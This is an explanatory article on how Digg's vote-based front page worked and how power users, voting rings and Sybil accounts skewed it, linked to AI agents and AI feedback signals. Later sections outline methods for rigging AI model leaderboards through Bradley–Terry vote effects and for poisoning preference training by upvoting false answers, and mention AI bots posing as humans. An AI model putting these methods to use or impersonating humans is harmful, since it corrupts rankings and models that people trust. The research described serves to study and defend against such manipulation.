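# Digg's power users and the manipulation of vote-based rankings by AI agents

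## How Digg turned votes into a front page

Digg is a news website whose front page originally depended on its users' votes. Kevin Rose, Owen Byrne, Ron Gorodetzky and Jay Adelson launched it in December 2004. Rose wanted a more social version of Slashdot, a technology news site run by editors, and wondered whether readers would find good stories that the editors missed. Digg produced no news of its own, but anyone who registered could submit a link to another site, and other users could vote for it. By February 2007 Digg claimed about 900,000 registered users and 20 million visitors a month, according to *The Wizards of Buzz*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Warren and Jurgensen, 2007).

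A small group of Digg's users gained a lot of influence over what everyone else read, and some of them coordinated their votes or sold them. Writers on AI now cite the episode as a warning about AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, for example by opening accounts, posting and voting. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on how Digg counted votes and which users saw a story before they voted.

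### From submission to promotion or burial

A vote for a story was called a digg, and every story began with one from its submitter. The story then entered the upcoming queue, which listed new submissions with the latest first, fifteen to a page. Much of what outsiders know about the queue comes from Lerman (2008), who used hourly copies of Digg's technology pages from May 2006 to follow stories from submission in *Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation*. Newer submissions pushed a story down the queue at 3.6 pages an hour, so it left the first page after about seventeen minutes. Stories that were not promoted within about a day dropped out of the queue, many with only the submitter's vote.

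Of the 2,858 stories that users submitted over roughly one day, 98 reached the front page, or about 3.4 percent. Lerman saw no front-page story with fewer than 44 votes and no story in the queue with more than 42, so the threshold that month must have been about 43.

Digg used an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many votes into one ranking. It kept the exact formula secret to make it harder to game, and revised it from time to time. Judging from the outside, Lerman thought in *Social Networks and Social Information Filtering on Digg* that the formula depended on both the number of diggs and how quickly they came. The sharp boundary at 43 diggs in the May 2006 data suggests that speed mattered little, though a story had only a day to reach that boundary, which set a minimum speed.

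Later versions also considered who was voting. In November 2006, after users accused a "cabal" of top contributors of voting for one another's stories, Digg began to factor in how varied a story's voters were. A few months later, Search Engine Land's *Digg Friending 101 & The Top Diggers List* estimated from outside the company that 40 votes from a group of connected friends no longer weighed as much as 40 from random users. Rose confirmed the principle in January 2008, in a statement quoted in BetaNews' *Digg overhauls its definition of 'popular' articles* (2008). He reasoned that varied support shows that a wide range of people will like the story. One user answered that the most diggs should always win, even if brigades were voting. This user treated the count as the result, while Rose treated the early diggs as a sample for predicting how the whole readership would react. Forty like-minded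 people make a poor sample for that purpose.

Users could also vote against a story by burying it as spam, as a duplicate or as inappropriate. Enough buries removed a story, but they did not change its number of diggs. On Reddit, a rival site, a vote against a story lowered its score. In a statement from about April 2006, which the blogger Thomas Hawk reproduced, Rose said that the number of reports needed varied with the number of diggs a story had, and that a story could be removed in the queue or after promotion. Digg listed the people who had dugg a story but not those who had buried it, so a submitter whose story vanished could not tell whether users had disliked it, a few opponents had organised against it or Digg's staff had intervened. In 2006 some users suspected the staff.

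Most visitors read only the front page, so a few dozen early voters decided which stories most visitors would get the chance to vote on. Promoted stories also moved down the front page far more slowly than they had moved down the queue, and Lerman found that they stayed on its first page for more than five hours. *Social Dynamics of Digg* (Hogg and Lerman, 2018) later used the full voting records of the 3,553 stories promoted in June 2009, which received more than 3 million votes in total. Votes came in slowly while a story was in the queue, jumped when it was promoted and tailed off over a few days. Some promoted stories ended with a few hundred votes and others with thousands.

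### Friends, fans and the Top Users list

Some of those early voters came through Digg's friend lists rather than the queue. Any user could list another as a friend by clicking on that person's profile, without their consent. If Ann listed Bob as a friend, she became his fan and saw what he submitted and dugg, but he didn't see her activity unless he listed her too. Bob could see that Ann had listed him, though, so users often befriended well-known users to get their attention.

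The friends interface showed each user the stories that friends had submitted, dugg or commented on in the previous 48 hours, and marked them with a green ribbon. This was a sensible way to find stories, because by early 2007 Digg was receiving more than 5,000 submissions a day, far more than anyone could read, and people with similar tastes made a decent filter. About half of the 139,409 users who voted on the promoted stories of June 2009 had listed at least one friend.

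The friends interface also showed a story to the fans of each user who dugg it, which could bring it more votes. Lerman looked at 96 front-page stories whose submitters had fewer than twenty fans. After five users besides the submitter had voted, 75 were visible to at least one user through the friends interface, and after 25 such votes, all 96 were.

How much this mattered can be seen in a simple model that Lerman built. Let *r* be the chance that a user who sees a story will digg it. Lerman supposed that ten people a minute visited Digg, that 30 percent of them opened the queue, and that 30 percent of the people on any page of the queue went on to the next. After *t* minutes a story had slid 0.06*t* pages down, so it was gathering votes at this rate per minute:

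*r* × 10 × 0.3 × 0.3^(0.06*t*)

Over time, this adds up to about 42*r* + 1 votes, including the submitter's own. Without fans, even a story that everybody dugg on sight would stop at 43 votes, right at the threshold. With the threshold set at 40, a story with an *r* of 0.9 from a user without fans did not reach the front page, but one with an *r* of only 0.1 from a user with 400 fans did.

The exact figures deserve little weight because Lerman assumed the visiting rate and the 30 percent shares rather than measuring them. In practice, about half of the 98 promoted stories came from little-known users outside the top ranks. This is compatible with the model, since a better-connected user who found such a story early could bring it to a wider group. The figures are less robust than the general point that a story relying on the queue alone had very little time to find voters.

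Until February 2007 Digg also published a list of its Top Users, ranked by how many of their stories had reached the front page. The list rewarded people who worked hard for the site and helped newcomers find users to befriend. This helped successful users become more successful. Lerman estimated that the share of a user's submissions promoted to the front page was about 0.002 times their number of fans, so a user with 100 fans could expect one submission in five to succeed. Each promotion brought in about one new fan. Users also gained about 0.03 fans a week for every front-page story they had ever had, even in weeks when they submitted nothing, which Lerman attributed to their place on the list.

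A user with 100 fans and 200 past front-page stories who submits ten links in a week would get about two onto the front page. Those two would bring two new fans, and past success would bring six more. These estimates come from straight-line fits to scattered data on a handful of users, and some of the six fans may have come from old stories or comments rather than Digg's list of top users. Still, they suggest that an established user's following could grow mostly through reputation.

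Digg took the list down in February 2007. In a statement quoted in Bokardo's *Digg Scraps Top Diggers List*, Rose complained that some outlets were blaming top users for efforts to manipulate the site, and said Digg had better ways to introduce users to one another. Adelson, by then the chief executive, told Warren and Jurgensen that the list had become a target for manipulators. Others soon rebuilt the list from public data, and the top users kept their existing fans.

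### What promotion was worth

A front-page story typically sent an extra 10,000 to 15,000 visitors to the site it linked to, according to *Digg This* (2007), David Cohn's first-hand account in the Columbia Journalism Review. Cohn was a journalism student ranked forty-third on Digg at the time. The extra visitors brought in money for sites that relied on advertising. Warren and Jurgensen describe a family-oriented website, Famster, that had few visitors until a teenager named Henry Wang posted a link to it on Digg. Traffic rose to as many as 50,000 visitors a day during its week on the front page.

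Digg paid its contributors nothing, but others offered them money. In July 2006, the head of Netscape's rival news site publicly offered $1,000 a month to the top contributors on Digg and similar sites, CNNMoney reported in *Calacanis makes desperate bid to woo Digg fans* (2006). Less openly, one site promised a top user $100 for every submission he got onto the front page, and a small trade in votes also developed.

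For many users, though, the reward was the rank itself. Wang, who was seventeen, spent three hours a day on Digg, once reached second place and mentioned it on his college applications. He later accepted payment from Netscape as well. Cohn wrote that many users saw Digg as a game and a change in the formula as one more obstacle to get past.

### A short chronology

- **December 2004:** Digg launches, with a focus on technology news.
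- **June 2006:** It adds politics, sports and entertainment.
- **February 2007:** Digg removes the Top Users list.
- **July 2008:** Google holds advanced talks to buy the company for a reported $200 million, but no deal follows. At its height Digg drew around 40 million visitors a month, according to a news report quoted by Tsai, in *Digg Returns*.
- **August 2010:** Digg releases a redesign, version 4, which many users hate. Traffic drops and much of the audience leaves for Reddit.
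- **July 2012:** The company sells itself in parts. Betaworks, a technology firm, pays $500,000 for the brand, website and technology, and relaunches Digg with a front page chosen by editors.
- **March 2025:** After two more changes of owner, Rose buys Digg back together with Alexis Ohanian, a cofounder of Reddit.
- **January to March 2026:** A new Digg, with digging and burying restored, opens to the public on January 14 and closes on March 14. Its chief executive blames automated accounts, among other problems.
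- **May 2026:** Digg returns in its present form, as an aggregator of news about AI. At the relaunch it followed 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, picked out from their connections on the social network X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Rose, again chief executive, promised other topics later.

### Power users, voting rings and Sybil attacks

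Power users are the few users whose submissions and votes account for a large share of promoted stories. Cohn was a minor power user. Each morning he submitted three or four articles he had enjoyed, and Digg notified more than two hundred people. This didn't require an agreement with any of them or break any rules.

A voting ring is a group that agrees to vote for the same items whatever their merit, such as ten bloggers who promise to digg all of each other's posts without reading them. If they agree to bury a competitor's posts, they are a bury brigade. Collusion is a broader term for any coordination between distinct voters to change a result. It also covers a marketer who pays strangers to digg a link.

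In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many accounts to be counted as many voters. Someone with fifty accounts and a script could have single-handedly pushed a story past the May 2006 threshold. People may have tried this on Digg. Readers of Hawk's blog discussed a series of accounts that had dugg the same stories one after another, and one reader took the accounts' alphabetical order as a sign of a script.

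A vote count alone does not show whether a story's diggs came from loyal fans, a ring or one person's spare accounts. Fans and a ring can be hard to distinguish even for someone who knows all the voters. Two users who are fans of each other and habitually digg each other's submissions behave much like members of a ring, although neither has agreed to anything.

A digg is a feedback signal, a vote, rating or click that a system uses to rank content or train a model. AI developers also depend on such signals. Public leaderboards rank AI models by people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers, and developers use people's ratings to train models to give more of the kinds of answers that people rated well.

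## Three views of what the Digg case shows

Writers disagree about what went wrong at Digg, and so about what it can teach people who run vote-based systems. Some think that small groups can ruin the trust a voting site depends on, and that AI agents make this easy. Others think that Digg's heavy users earned their influence and that the site failed for unrelated reasons. A third view is that Digg is a poor guide to AI, because the votes that rank and train AI models have weaknesses of their own. Few people have argued any of these views in full, and several accept parts of more than one.

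### Trust in the votes

Readers of a page ranked by votes usually assume the top story is the one the community liked best. *Manipulating Algorithms for Advantage in a Public Sphere*, a text from MIT's Civic Media class, describes how tempting it is to treat such a site as a constant poll of the public, then uses Digg to show how bad actors can exploit that assumption. A vote count does not show whether a group coordinated the votes, so readers who learn that such groups exist have reason to doubt the honest counts too. A small group can therefore do far more damage than the number of stories it promotes would suggest.

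Contributors can lose faith as well. The blogger Stephen Downes described a row after a power user's exact copy of an earlier post received 3,000 diggs, while the original got almost none. One Digg user commented that many people had stopped submitting stories because they expected them to fail however good they were. If so, Digg was losing the wide pool of contributors that had made its front page worth reading.

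The best-known statement of this view comes from Justin Mezzell, chief executive of the relaunched Digg that closed in March 2026. In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Mezzell wrote that spammers arrived almost as soon as the site opened. They wanted links from Digg because Google still treated it as reputable, so its links could raise a page's search ranking. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors, but this was not enough. Mezzell concluded that a community platform has lost its foundation when nobody can trust that the votes and comments are real. He added that other companies have the same problem, but that it hurt Digg more because "trust is the product".

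At a conference in October 2025, Kevin Rose predicted that bots would pass themselves off as humans as the cost of deploying agents fell to next to nothing. He proposed small communities of trusted users, with some proof that each user was human, according to TechCrunch's *Digg founder Kevin Rose on the need for trusted social communities* (2025). After the closure, Rose discussed the causes on Digg's podcast, Diggnation. The notes to that episode, *Hard Truths* (2026), describe AI-powered spam that eroded trust faster than a small team could respond. Rose and Mezzell both also said that the new site had never caught on. Mezzell admitted that the company had underestimated how loyal people were to their existing communities elsewhere.

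These statements concern the 2026 site, but they connect to the original Digg through the work that organised voting used to take. The Digg Patriots, a group of conservative users who coordinated their votes by email, put a lot of effort into finding reliable allies. Peterson's *Bury Until They Change Their Ways* quotes a member who advised the others to build up 90 to 100 friends who would digg their stories early, in return for digging every one of those friends' stories early. An AI agent could do this around the clock, and someone with a hundred agents would not need allies.

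Some researchers expect agents to do more than save labour. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), agents could run thousands of experiments an hour to learn which content gets a response. If platforms responded by relying on follower counts and verification badges to decide whom to trust, attention would shift towards people who were already famous. On a site like Digg, this would strengthen the power users. By contrast, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, attributes the manipulation there to human operators who reused tactics they had developed on human platforms.

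*The Digg Lesson* (2026), by the forum software company Discourse, warns that other platforms will probably share Digg's fate if they do not invest in safeguards, which Discourse sells. It blames the 2026 closure on missing safeguards rather than on the bots themselves, and the original Digg's fall on the 2010 redesign. Discourse therefore supports the warning about agents but does not claim that small groups of voters caused the first site's decline.

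### Influence that users earned

Andrew Sorcini, a film editor in Los Angeles, was known on Digg as MrBabyMan. By November 2008 he had put about 3,000 stories on the front page, more than any other user. In *Andy Sorcini*, a 2008 interview by Adrian Bye, he said that he spent four to five hours a day on Digg, mostly after his wife and daughter were in bed. People offered him money at least a couple of times a week. He turned it down and told them he would look at their stories and submit any good ones for free, though most were marketing that Digg's users would immediately recognize as such.

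Sorcini also denied making deals over votes. When he noticed several good stories on the front page from the same person, he added that person as a friend. He then looked through his friends' submissions for stories that he liked or thought other users would like. He admitted that he often judged a story by its title and summary, and said he had seen enough front-page stories to recognize one immediately. On this account, friends voted for one another because they shared a taste and had a record of finding good stories. Only 27 percent of Sorcini's own submissions reached the front page, a modest rate for someone said to control it.

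He thought his critics assumed some artificial influence because they could not see how else a handful of people could be so popular. In January 2009 he told the Los Angeles Times, for *Social Status*, that the criticism was "a natural artifact of being successful". He also believed the site was worse without its heavy users. He recalled that after Digg banned more than 80 of them, the front page looked miserable for about a week and carried obvious marketing and spam.

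Tamar Weinberg, another top submitter, defended the fans' votes in Techipedia's *Confessions and Reflections of a Former Digg Addict*. Weinberg argued that these votes should not count for less, because fans who have repeatedly enjoyed someone's submissions have good grounds for trusting the next one. Digg changed its formula to curb coordinated voting, but in Weinberg's view the changes penalised the most committed users and drove them to beg for votes, which became a full-time job.

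Lerman gives this defence some academic support. Fans dugg their friends' stories much more often than chance would explain, which Lerman took to mean that people tend to like what their friends submit, but Lerman also warned that this pattern could lead to a "tyranny of the minority" on the front page. Some successful users had similar doubts. Roy Schestowitz, whom more than 2,000 people had listed as a friend, wrote in *My Take on How Digg Works* (2008) that he never coordinated with anyone and that his followers had chosen to follow him. He still called Digg's democracy "an illusion at best", partly because so few people saw what lesser-known users submitted.

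The Digg Patriots are harder to defend in this way, because they did coordinate. They argued that they were outnumbered, and one member later called the group "a rude wake-up call" to left-wing users who had grown smug. Peterson, who read nearly 13,000 of the group's emails, explains that Digg's design looked unfair to them because users were meant to vote without consulting one another, which favours whichever side has more voters.

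Suppose 100 people see every story in the queue, 60 of them liberal and 40 conservative, and each person diggs every story from their own side and no others. At the May 2006 threshold of about 43 diggs, every liberal story reaches the front page and no conservative story does. If the conservatives recruit a few more voters by email, their stories reach it too. Political parties do much the same when they get out the vote, and Peterson accepts that one could see the Patriots as a determined minority doing this. But he calls what they did "user-generated censorship" because they also organised to bury liberal stories. He argues that how people judge the group depends on how they think online politics should work.

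These groups may have had little to do with Digg's decline. Will Larson, an engineer who joined Digg a few months before the August 2010 redesign, recalls in *Digg's v4 launch* that a change to Google's search ranking had already cut monthly traffic in half. Digg was losing money, its senior engineers were leaving, and it could not easily raise more funds. Larson mentions fraudulent voting rings that sold access to the front page, but only as one of several problems. He now thinks the company was right to launch the redesign before it was ready, because the alternative was to give up.

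The technology blogger Dave Farquhar is less forgiving in *Digg v4 and lessons not learned* (2026), which blames the redesign for destroying a thriving site in about six weeks. He and Larson disagree about how healthy Digg was before the redesign, but in both accounts the power users were not the main cause of its fall.

### Different weaknesses in AI systems

The argument that Digg is a poor guide to AI has no known advocate. It combines findings by researchers who were studying AI systems, and their work does not commit them to any conclusion about Digg.

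The part about model leaderboards rests mainly on *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Most leaderboards use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a ranking. It gives every AI model a score, chosen so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. Because the formula fits all the scores together, a vote can affect models that were not in the comparison. For example, someone who wants model A to overtake model B can vote for a weak model C over B. This lowers B's score, and A may move past B without having answered anything. On Digg, by contrast, a vote for one story did not change any other story's count.

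*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Only about 1 percent of its comparisons involve any particular model, so a manipulator who could use only those would waste most of their time. But the ranking formula also lets votes on comparisons between other models change the target model's rank.

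Fleisig and colleagues also describe ways to manipulate a ranking without dishonest votes. A developer could widen A's lead over B by entering several copies of a model that usually beats B but loses to A. Or, if A handles Amharic well and its rivals do not, A's supporters could ask all their questions in Amharic and vote sincerely for the better answer. A search for fake accounts would miss both methods. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the problem to the formula and conclude that even a leaderboard run impartially and in good faith is vulnerable. They cite elections as a precedent, including some in the Pacific state of Kiribati, where the method of counting votes has the same flaw.

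For votes that train models, the main support comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study of preference training, which adjusts a model to people's ratings. In the attack it describes, an ordinary user, without a ring or spare accounts, asks a model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. A few hundred such ratings could be enough to make the model state the falsehood in quite different conversations. Hillel and colleagues also cite evidence that the harm depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. If so, having many honest users may offer little protection.

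The damage is also harder to see than on Digg, where users could look up who had dugg a story. A person who asks a model a question cannot tell whose ratings shaped the answer. Someone who had learned from Digg to look for friends who vote together would miss the damage.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Did small groups steer Digg's ranking? Nobody disputes that a few users supplied a large share of the front page. The dispute is over whether their friends would have dugg the same stories if strangers had submitted them.

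2. Did this sink the site? Power users could have dominated the front page without driving readers away. Much depends on when people left, and on how far the lost search traffic and the redesign can explain it.

3. What do agents change? If they only make the old tricks cheaper, Digg's experience should carry over, with larger numbers. If they can do things that no ring could, it may be a weak guide even for other voting sites. It also matters what the automated accounts wanted in 2026, since a spammer who is after a link may not care about the front page.

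4. Do model rankings and training share Digg's weakness? They do if the weakness is that people with a stake in the result can vote. They share much less if it lies in friend lists, a public queue and a low threshold.

5. Can defences hold? Mezzell's team tried several and failed. Discourse thinks that a site can cope if new accounts have to earn their privileges and software flags suspicious behaviour early. Fleisig and colleagues would change the formula so that manipulation achieves less. Rose wants proof that each user is human, which would do nothing to stop a group like the Digg Patriots, whose members were real people.

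## Mutual voting among Digg's top users

Digg's top users often voted for one another's stories, and nobody who has studied the site's voting records disputes this. It is harder to tell how many of those stories would have failed without those votes, and whether the users had agreed to help one another or were just following the same people.

### From fans' votes to the front page

Suppose a user with 200 fans submitted a story in May 2006, when stories needed about 43 diggs to reach the front page. The story could get there in three steps.

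1. The story appears on the friends page of all 200 fans, with the newest activity at the top. Each fan can digg it there with one click, without opening the article. If a tenth of them do, the story has 21 diggs, including the submitter's own.
2. Those 20 voters have fans too, who now see the story on their own friends pages. If this reaches 1,000 new people and one in fifty of them diggs the story, it has 41.
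3. Strangers browsing the queue find a story that already has a few dozen diggs. Two of them add their own, and Digg promotes it.

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a well-connected user needed few diggs from strangers. A user without fans had to get all 42 further diggs from people who found the story in the queue.

Early diggs could themselves also attract later ones. Bokardo's September 2006 essay *Digg's Design Dilemma* retells blogger Tara Hunt's conversation with people who gamed Digg. They asked their friends for the first diggs and found that once a story passed a certain count, other users would digg it if they were "remotely interested in the topic".

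Some evidence supports each of the first two steps. *Social Browsing & Information Filtering in Social Media* (2007) looked at 514 highly ranked users who had each submitted at least 50 stories. Those with more fans got a larger share of their submissions onto the front page, although the data were noisy. Success also brought users new fans, so the correlation alone does not show which came first.

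The evidence for the second step comes from the 96 front-page stories by little-known users that Lerman examined in 2006. For 23 of them, at least one of the next 25 diggs came from a fan of the submitter or of the first five voters, which was more than chance would predict. But after the first fifteen voters, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. The data therefore support an initial wave of votes from fans better than a long chain of votes from fans of fans.

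### Lerman's test for chance

Besides the hourly copies of Digg's technology pages, Lerman's 2006 study used the friend lists of the 1,020 highest-ranked users. For 195 front-page stories, Lerman also had the names of the submitter and the next 215 people to digg the story. These lists contained 15,742 different people. Users with at least one fan submitted 102 of the stories, and for 100 of those, the 215 voters included some of the submitter's fans.

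To see whether this could be a coincidence, Lerman treated the 215 voters as a random draw from the 15,742. If the submitter has *K* fans, the chance that exactly *k* of them turn up among the voters is

*P*(*k*) = C(215, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(215 − *k*), with *p* = *K* / 15,742

where C(215, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 215. A submitter with 100 fans should expect 215 × 100 / 15,742 of them, or about 1.4. By chance alone, a quarter of such stories would get no diggs from fans at all, and only about one in eighty would get five or more. Ten or more would happen less than once in half a million stories.

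The numbers of fans Lerman observed among voters had an average probability of 0.005 of occurring by chance, excluding the two stories that no fan dugg, and 0.023 with those stories included. For the first 25 voters, the average probability was 0.003. By chance, a submitter with 100 fans should expect only 0.16 of them among 25 voters, so fans were voting in large numbers and early, when their votes did most to get a story promoted.

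The test cannot separate the effect of the friends page from shared taste or heavy use. It rules out only that everyone in the pool was equally likely to digg any given story, which was never very plausible. The 195 lists have about 42,000 entries in total, so the average person in the pool dugg 2.7 of these stories. People who listed friends were probably much more active than that. If the 100 fans were ten times as active as the average voter, about 14 of them would digg any given story, whoever had submitted it.

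The stories' performance after promotion is better evidence. Fourteen of the site's top-ranked users submitted about half of the 98 stories from one day's submissions that reached the front page. Their stories finally averaged about 600 diggs, roughly half as many as stories from little-known users. If fans had only been quick to spot good stories, these stories should have done as well as anyone else's once all readers could see them. It seems that fans' votes got weaker stories onto the front page, while little-known users could get there only with widely appealing ones.

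This comparison isn't conclusive either. A few big hits from unknown users could have raised their average, and stories that barely reached the front page would be the most informative. But later work suggests the same conclusion. Lerman and a colleague reported in 2008 that stories which spread mainly outside the submitter's network tended to become popular. The University of Southern California, Lerman's employer, reported in 2010 that Digg's "super users" could help move a story to the front page but had relatively little influence over whether it spread widely beyond Digg.

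### Promotion in 2009

*Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network* (Zhu, 2009) contains the largest set of measurements. Zhu mapped Digg's friend network by following links outward from Kevin Rose's account until no new users appeared. This found 580,228 users, who cast about nine in ten of the site's diggs. Zhu then recorded voting from March 17 to April 16, 2009. Users submitted 257,536 stories during that period, and 4,571 of them (1.8 percent) reached the front page.

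Digg promoted no story with fewer than 15 diggs, but it passed over about 20,000 stories that had 15 or more. These made up 7.9 percent of all unpromoted stories and were over four times as numerous as the promoted ones. One of the stories it passed over had 1,936 diggs.

Many of these stories probably gathered diggs too slowly to be promoted. Zhu counted an unpromoted story's diggs over the whole month, but counted a promoted story's diggs only until its promotion. Of the promoted stories, 88.4 percent reached the front page within a day of submission and the rest within three days, so a story that got its fifteenth digg in the second week was too late. While in the queue, the stories that were later promoted gathered diggs about ten times as fast as the others.

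Who voted also seems to have mattered. Zhu scored each user with PageRank, a formula search engines use to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. On Digg, this gave a high score to users whom many well-followed people had listed as friends. When Zhu added up the voters' scores instead of counting their diggs, the unpromoted stories with the highest counts no longer stood out from the promoted ones. Many of the diggs for those unpromoted stories had come from poorly connected users. Zhu could not see Digg's formula, so this does not show that Digg weighted votes in the same way.

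A story could also fail for reasons other than a lack of diggs. An article criticising the DiggBar, Digg's toolbar, had nearly ten times as many diggs as promoted stories of the same age, but two months later it still hadn't reached the front page. Zhu took this as evidence of censorship by Digg, but users could instead have buried the article anonymously.

By 2009, the sharp threshold of May 2006 had become only a minimum, which is consistent with a formula that also depended on the speed and variety of the votes. Well-connected users still had an advantage because their fans voted quickly.

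Zhu also ranked users by how many of the promoted stories they had dugg before promotion. Each of the top 100 had dugg between 14.4 and 34.6 percent of them, or roughly 20 to 50 a day. So the average promoted story had early votes from at least 14 of these users, nearly enough to reach the minimum without anyone else. Between 24 and 45 percent of the stories they dugg in the queue reached the front page.

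This does not prove that their votes put the stories there. Zhu chose these users because they had voted early for so many successful stories, so their record was bound to look impressive, and someone good at predicting what other people like could have the same record. But 76 of the 100 were also among the best-connected 0.1 percent of the network, about 580 people, which suggests that each of their diggs had a large audience. Connections alone were not enough, since about 30 percent of that group did not digg anything all month.

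### How concentrated the front page was

Several people counted how many front-page stories came from the most successful submitters. *Few to many*, a summer 2006 post on the blog Rough Type, repeated figures from Duggtrends, a site that tracked Digg. In early 2008, Slate reported the top 100 users' shares of front-page stories for the previous two years. In *Digging Deeper into Digg* (2011), Spong analyzed a sample of 2,679 front-page stories submitted by 793 users for a research project at McMaster University. Lerman published two figures, the second in *User Participation in Social Media* (2007), which followed the top 1,000 users for about a year.

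| Count | Period | Users | Their share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerman, 2006 study | Up to May 2006 | Top 3% of 1,020 ranked users (about 30) | 35% | Front-page stories by those 1,020 users |
| Lerman, 2007 study | July 2006 | Top 3% of 1,000 ranked users (30) | 60% | Weekly promoted stories, apparently by those 1,000 users |
| Rough Type | Six weeks, summer 2006 | Top 10; top 100 | 30%; 55% | All front-page stories |
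| Slate | 2006; 2007 | Top 100 | 56%; 44% | All front-page stories |
| Spong | June 2010 to May 2011 | Top 25; top 50; top 100 | 30.7%; 43.1%; 58.2% | Sampled front-page stories |

Lerman's two figures both describe about 30 people, but the 35 percent is based on users' running totals and the 60 percent on weekly activity. Both seem to leave out stories submitted by users outside the top thousand, so they overstate the group's share of the whole front page. On the day in May 2006 that Lerman studied most closely, users outside the top thousand submitted 48 of the technology section's 98 promoted stories. Lerman later said in the university's 2010 report that the top 30 were responsible for "the vast majority" of front-page stories, a larger share than any of these counts show.

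The top users also submitted more than other users. In July 2006 the top 30 made 33 percent of the weekly submissions and had 60 percent of the promotions. If both figures are shares of the top thousand's activity, a submission from one of the 30 was about three times as likely to be promoted as one from the other 970. In the totals up to May 2006, the same ratio is only about 1.4, because the top 3 percent had made 28 percent of the submissions. Much of the concentration therefore came from how much the top users submitted, and an estimate of what mutual voting added should start from these ratios rather than from the shares in the table.

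Rough Type, citing Duggtrends, reported that only 2,287 of Digg's 445,000 registered users submitted anything in six weeks. That count seems too low, because Lerman found 1,570 people submitting technology stories in about one day that May. Duggtrends may have counted only users whose stories reached the front page. If so, its figures for the top 10 and top 100 users could still be right. Those figures also fit well with Slate's figure for 2006.

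The 58.2 percent is weak evidence for the reversal Spong saw in it, after the earlier decline from 56 to 44 percent. The sample was smaller than the number of stories Digg had promoted in a single month of 2009, and in a small sample a run of luck can lift a user into the top 100. The year also included the redesign of August 2010, after which traffic fell to about a third of its earlier level, so fewer people were competing for the front page. But the redesign can't explain all of the concentration, because Spong and two colleagues had already found in a one-month count from October 2009 that 38 users accounted for 46.1 percent of 375 stories.

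### The September 2006 controversy

In April 2006 the blog ForeverGeek published screenshots of two stories that the same sixteen people had dugg in the same order. On September 5 a user called jesusphreak posted an analysis titled "Digg the Rigged?" to support a claim that top users were conspiring to promote one another's stories automatically. It showed that members of the top 30 had dugg many of the recent popular stories. The accusation infuriated the top users, as well as other users who thought of the site as democratic and now saw that a "cabal" might be running it.

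The accusations also targeted Rose. He was among the early voters in both sets of evidence, and 119 of his 120 submissions had reached the front page, MacManus recalls in *Digg and the Power Laws of Silicon Valley in 2006*. Rose denied gaming his own site, according to Douglas in *How Digg outgrew its top users*.

Within days, Rose announced that Digg would soon give less weight to votes from users who followed a "gaming pattern," though he also said that Digg encouraged friends to digg one another's stories. Top users took the announcement as an accusation, and the user then ranked first publicly resigned.

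Lerman found a burst of activity among the top 1,000 users at the start of that month, followed by a long decline in how much they submitted, dugg and commented. Only three of the top ten users from July 2006 were still in the top ten the following May. Because the decline began before Digg changed the formula in November, Lerman attributed it to lasting bad feeling. Users kept adding friends at the usual rate during the dispute, and some began removing them only two weeks to a month later.

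Bad feeling may be only part of the explanation. Rose had announced the penalty almost immediately, so users could have lost interest in anticipation of it. Netscape was also hiring, and almost half of its sixteen paid contributors had been top contributors to Digg. Cohn names BloodJunkie, one of the two July leaders who stopped contributing altogether, among the Digg users who accepted pay from Netscape.

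### What Digg changed and what followed

The discount on friends' votes took effect in November 2006. Lerman repeated the one-day count that month and found 77 promoted stories from 63 users, compared with 98 from 60 in May. The average fell from 1.6 stories per successful user to 1.2. The top 30 also got a smaller share of their submissions promoted, and Cohn noticed that reaching the front page had become a bit harder. Slate's figure for the top 100 fell the following year. The discount probably reduced the top users' dominance, but they were also less active by then, which would have lowered their share anyway. Lerman worried that the discount might discourage people from listing friends at all.

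The removal of the Top Users list in February 2007 had less effect. The top users' activity had already been falling for weeks, and it stayed within its earlier range afterwards. The only clear change Lerman found was that the rankings became more static. This was an undesirable result for a measure against entrenched users, although Lerman did not establish the cause. Chris Finke, a developer who rebuilt the list, called its removal "an exercise in futility". Bokardo's *Digg's Design Dilemma Redux* disagreed, arguing that a list on another website attracts much less attention and so gives users less reason to compete for a place.

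In September 2007 Digg changed the friends page so that users had to open each of their friends' stories before digging it. Bokardo had argued a year earlier that the site's design was to blame and that adjusting the formula would only make users find new ways around it. After the change, Bokardo guessed that digging all of one's friends' stories would take about ten times as long, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

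Digg adjusted the formula again in January 2008, and top users again saw fewer of their stories promoted. They published an open letter and threatened a boycott. Cohn, who had written a year earlier that he worried about his own influence, started a petition, BetaNews reported. Digg's executives asked for patience, and Slate described the result as "a shaky truce". Slate concluded that the company did not believe the site could run smoothly without these users. The executives' polite reply may not show this, but Digg did have reason to keep them.

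### Agreement or habit

The identical lists from April 2006 could have arisen without a conspiracy, though they look like the best evidence of one. If sixteen people dugg a second story in random order, the chance of matching their order on the first would be about one in 21 trillion, so something must have linked the votes. The link could have been the friends page. If the two stories were next to each other on it, and each visitor dugg both, everyone would take the same place in both lists without planning to. A script could produce the same result.

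Lerman found that the mutual friendships among the 30 top-ranked users formed a single cluster, which could indicate a voting ring or just enthusiasts who had noticed one another's names on the front page. Sadlon, Sakamoto and colleagues, in *The Karma of digg*, found that people who submitted popular stories also read and voted for each other's stories, and explained this as reciprocity. Users may return votes without having agreed to do so, but those votes reflect more than their opinion of the story.

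Zhu measured how closely each user's diggs matched those of the user's friends, giving more weight to stories that several friends had dugg. The score runs from 0, for no stories in common, to 1, for the same pattern of votes. It was below 0.4 for 97.2 percent of users and above 0.5 for only 1.9 percent. In the 2009 version of the paper, Zhu concluded that the friends interface had no substantial influence on most users.

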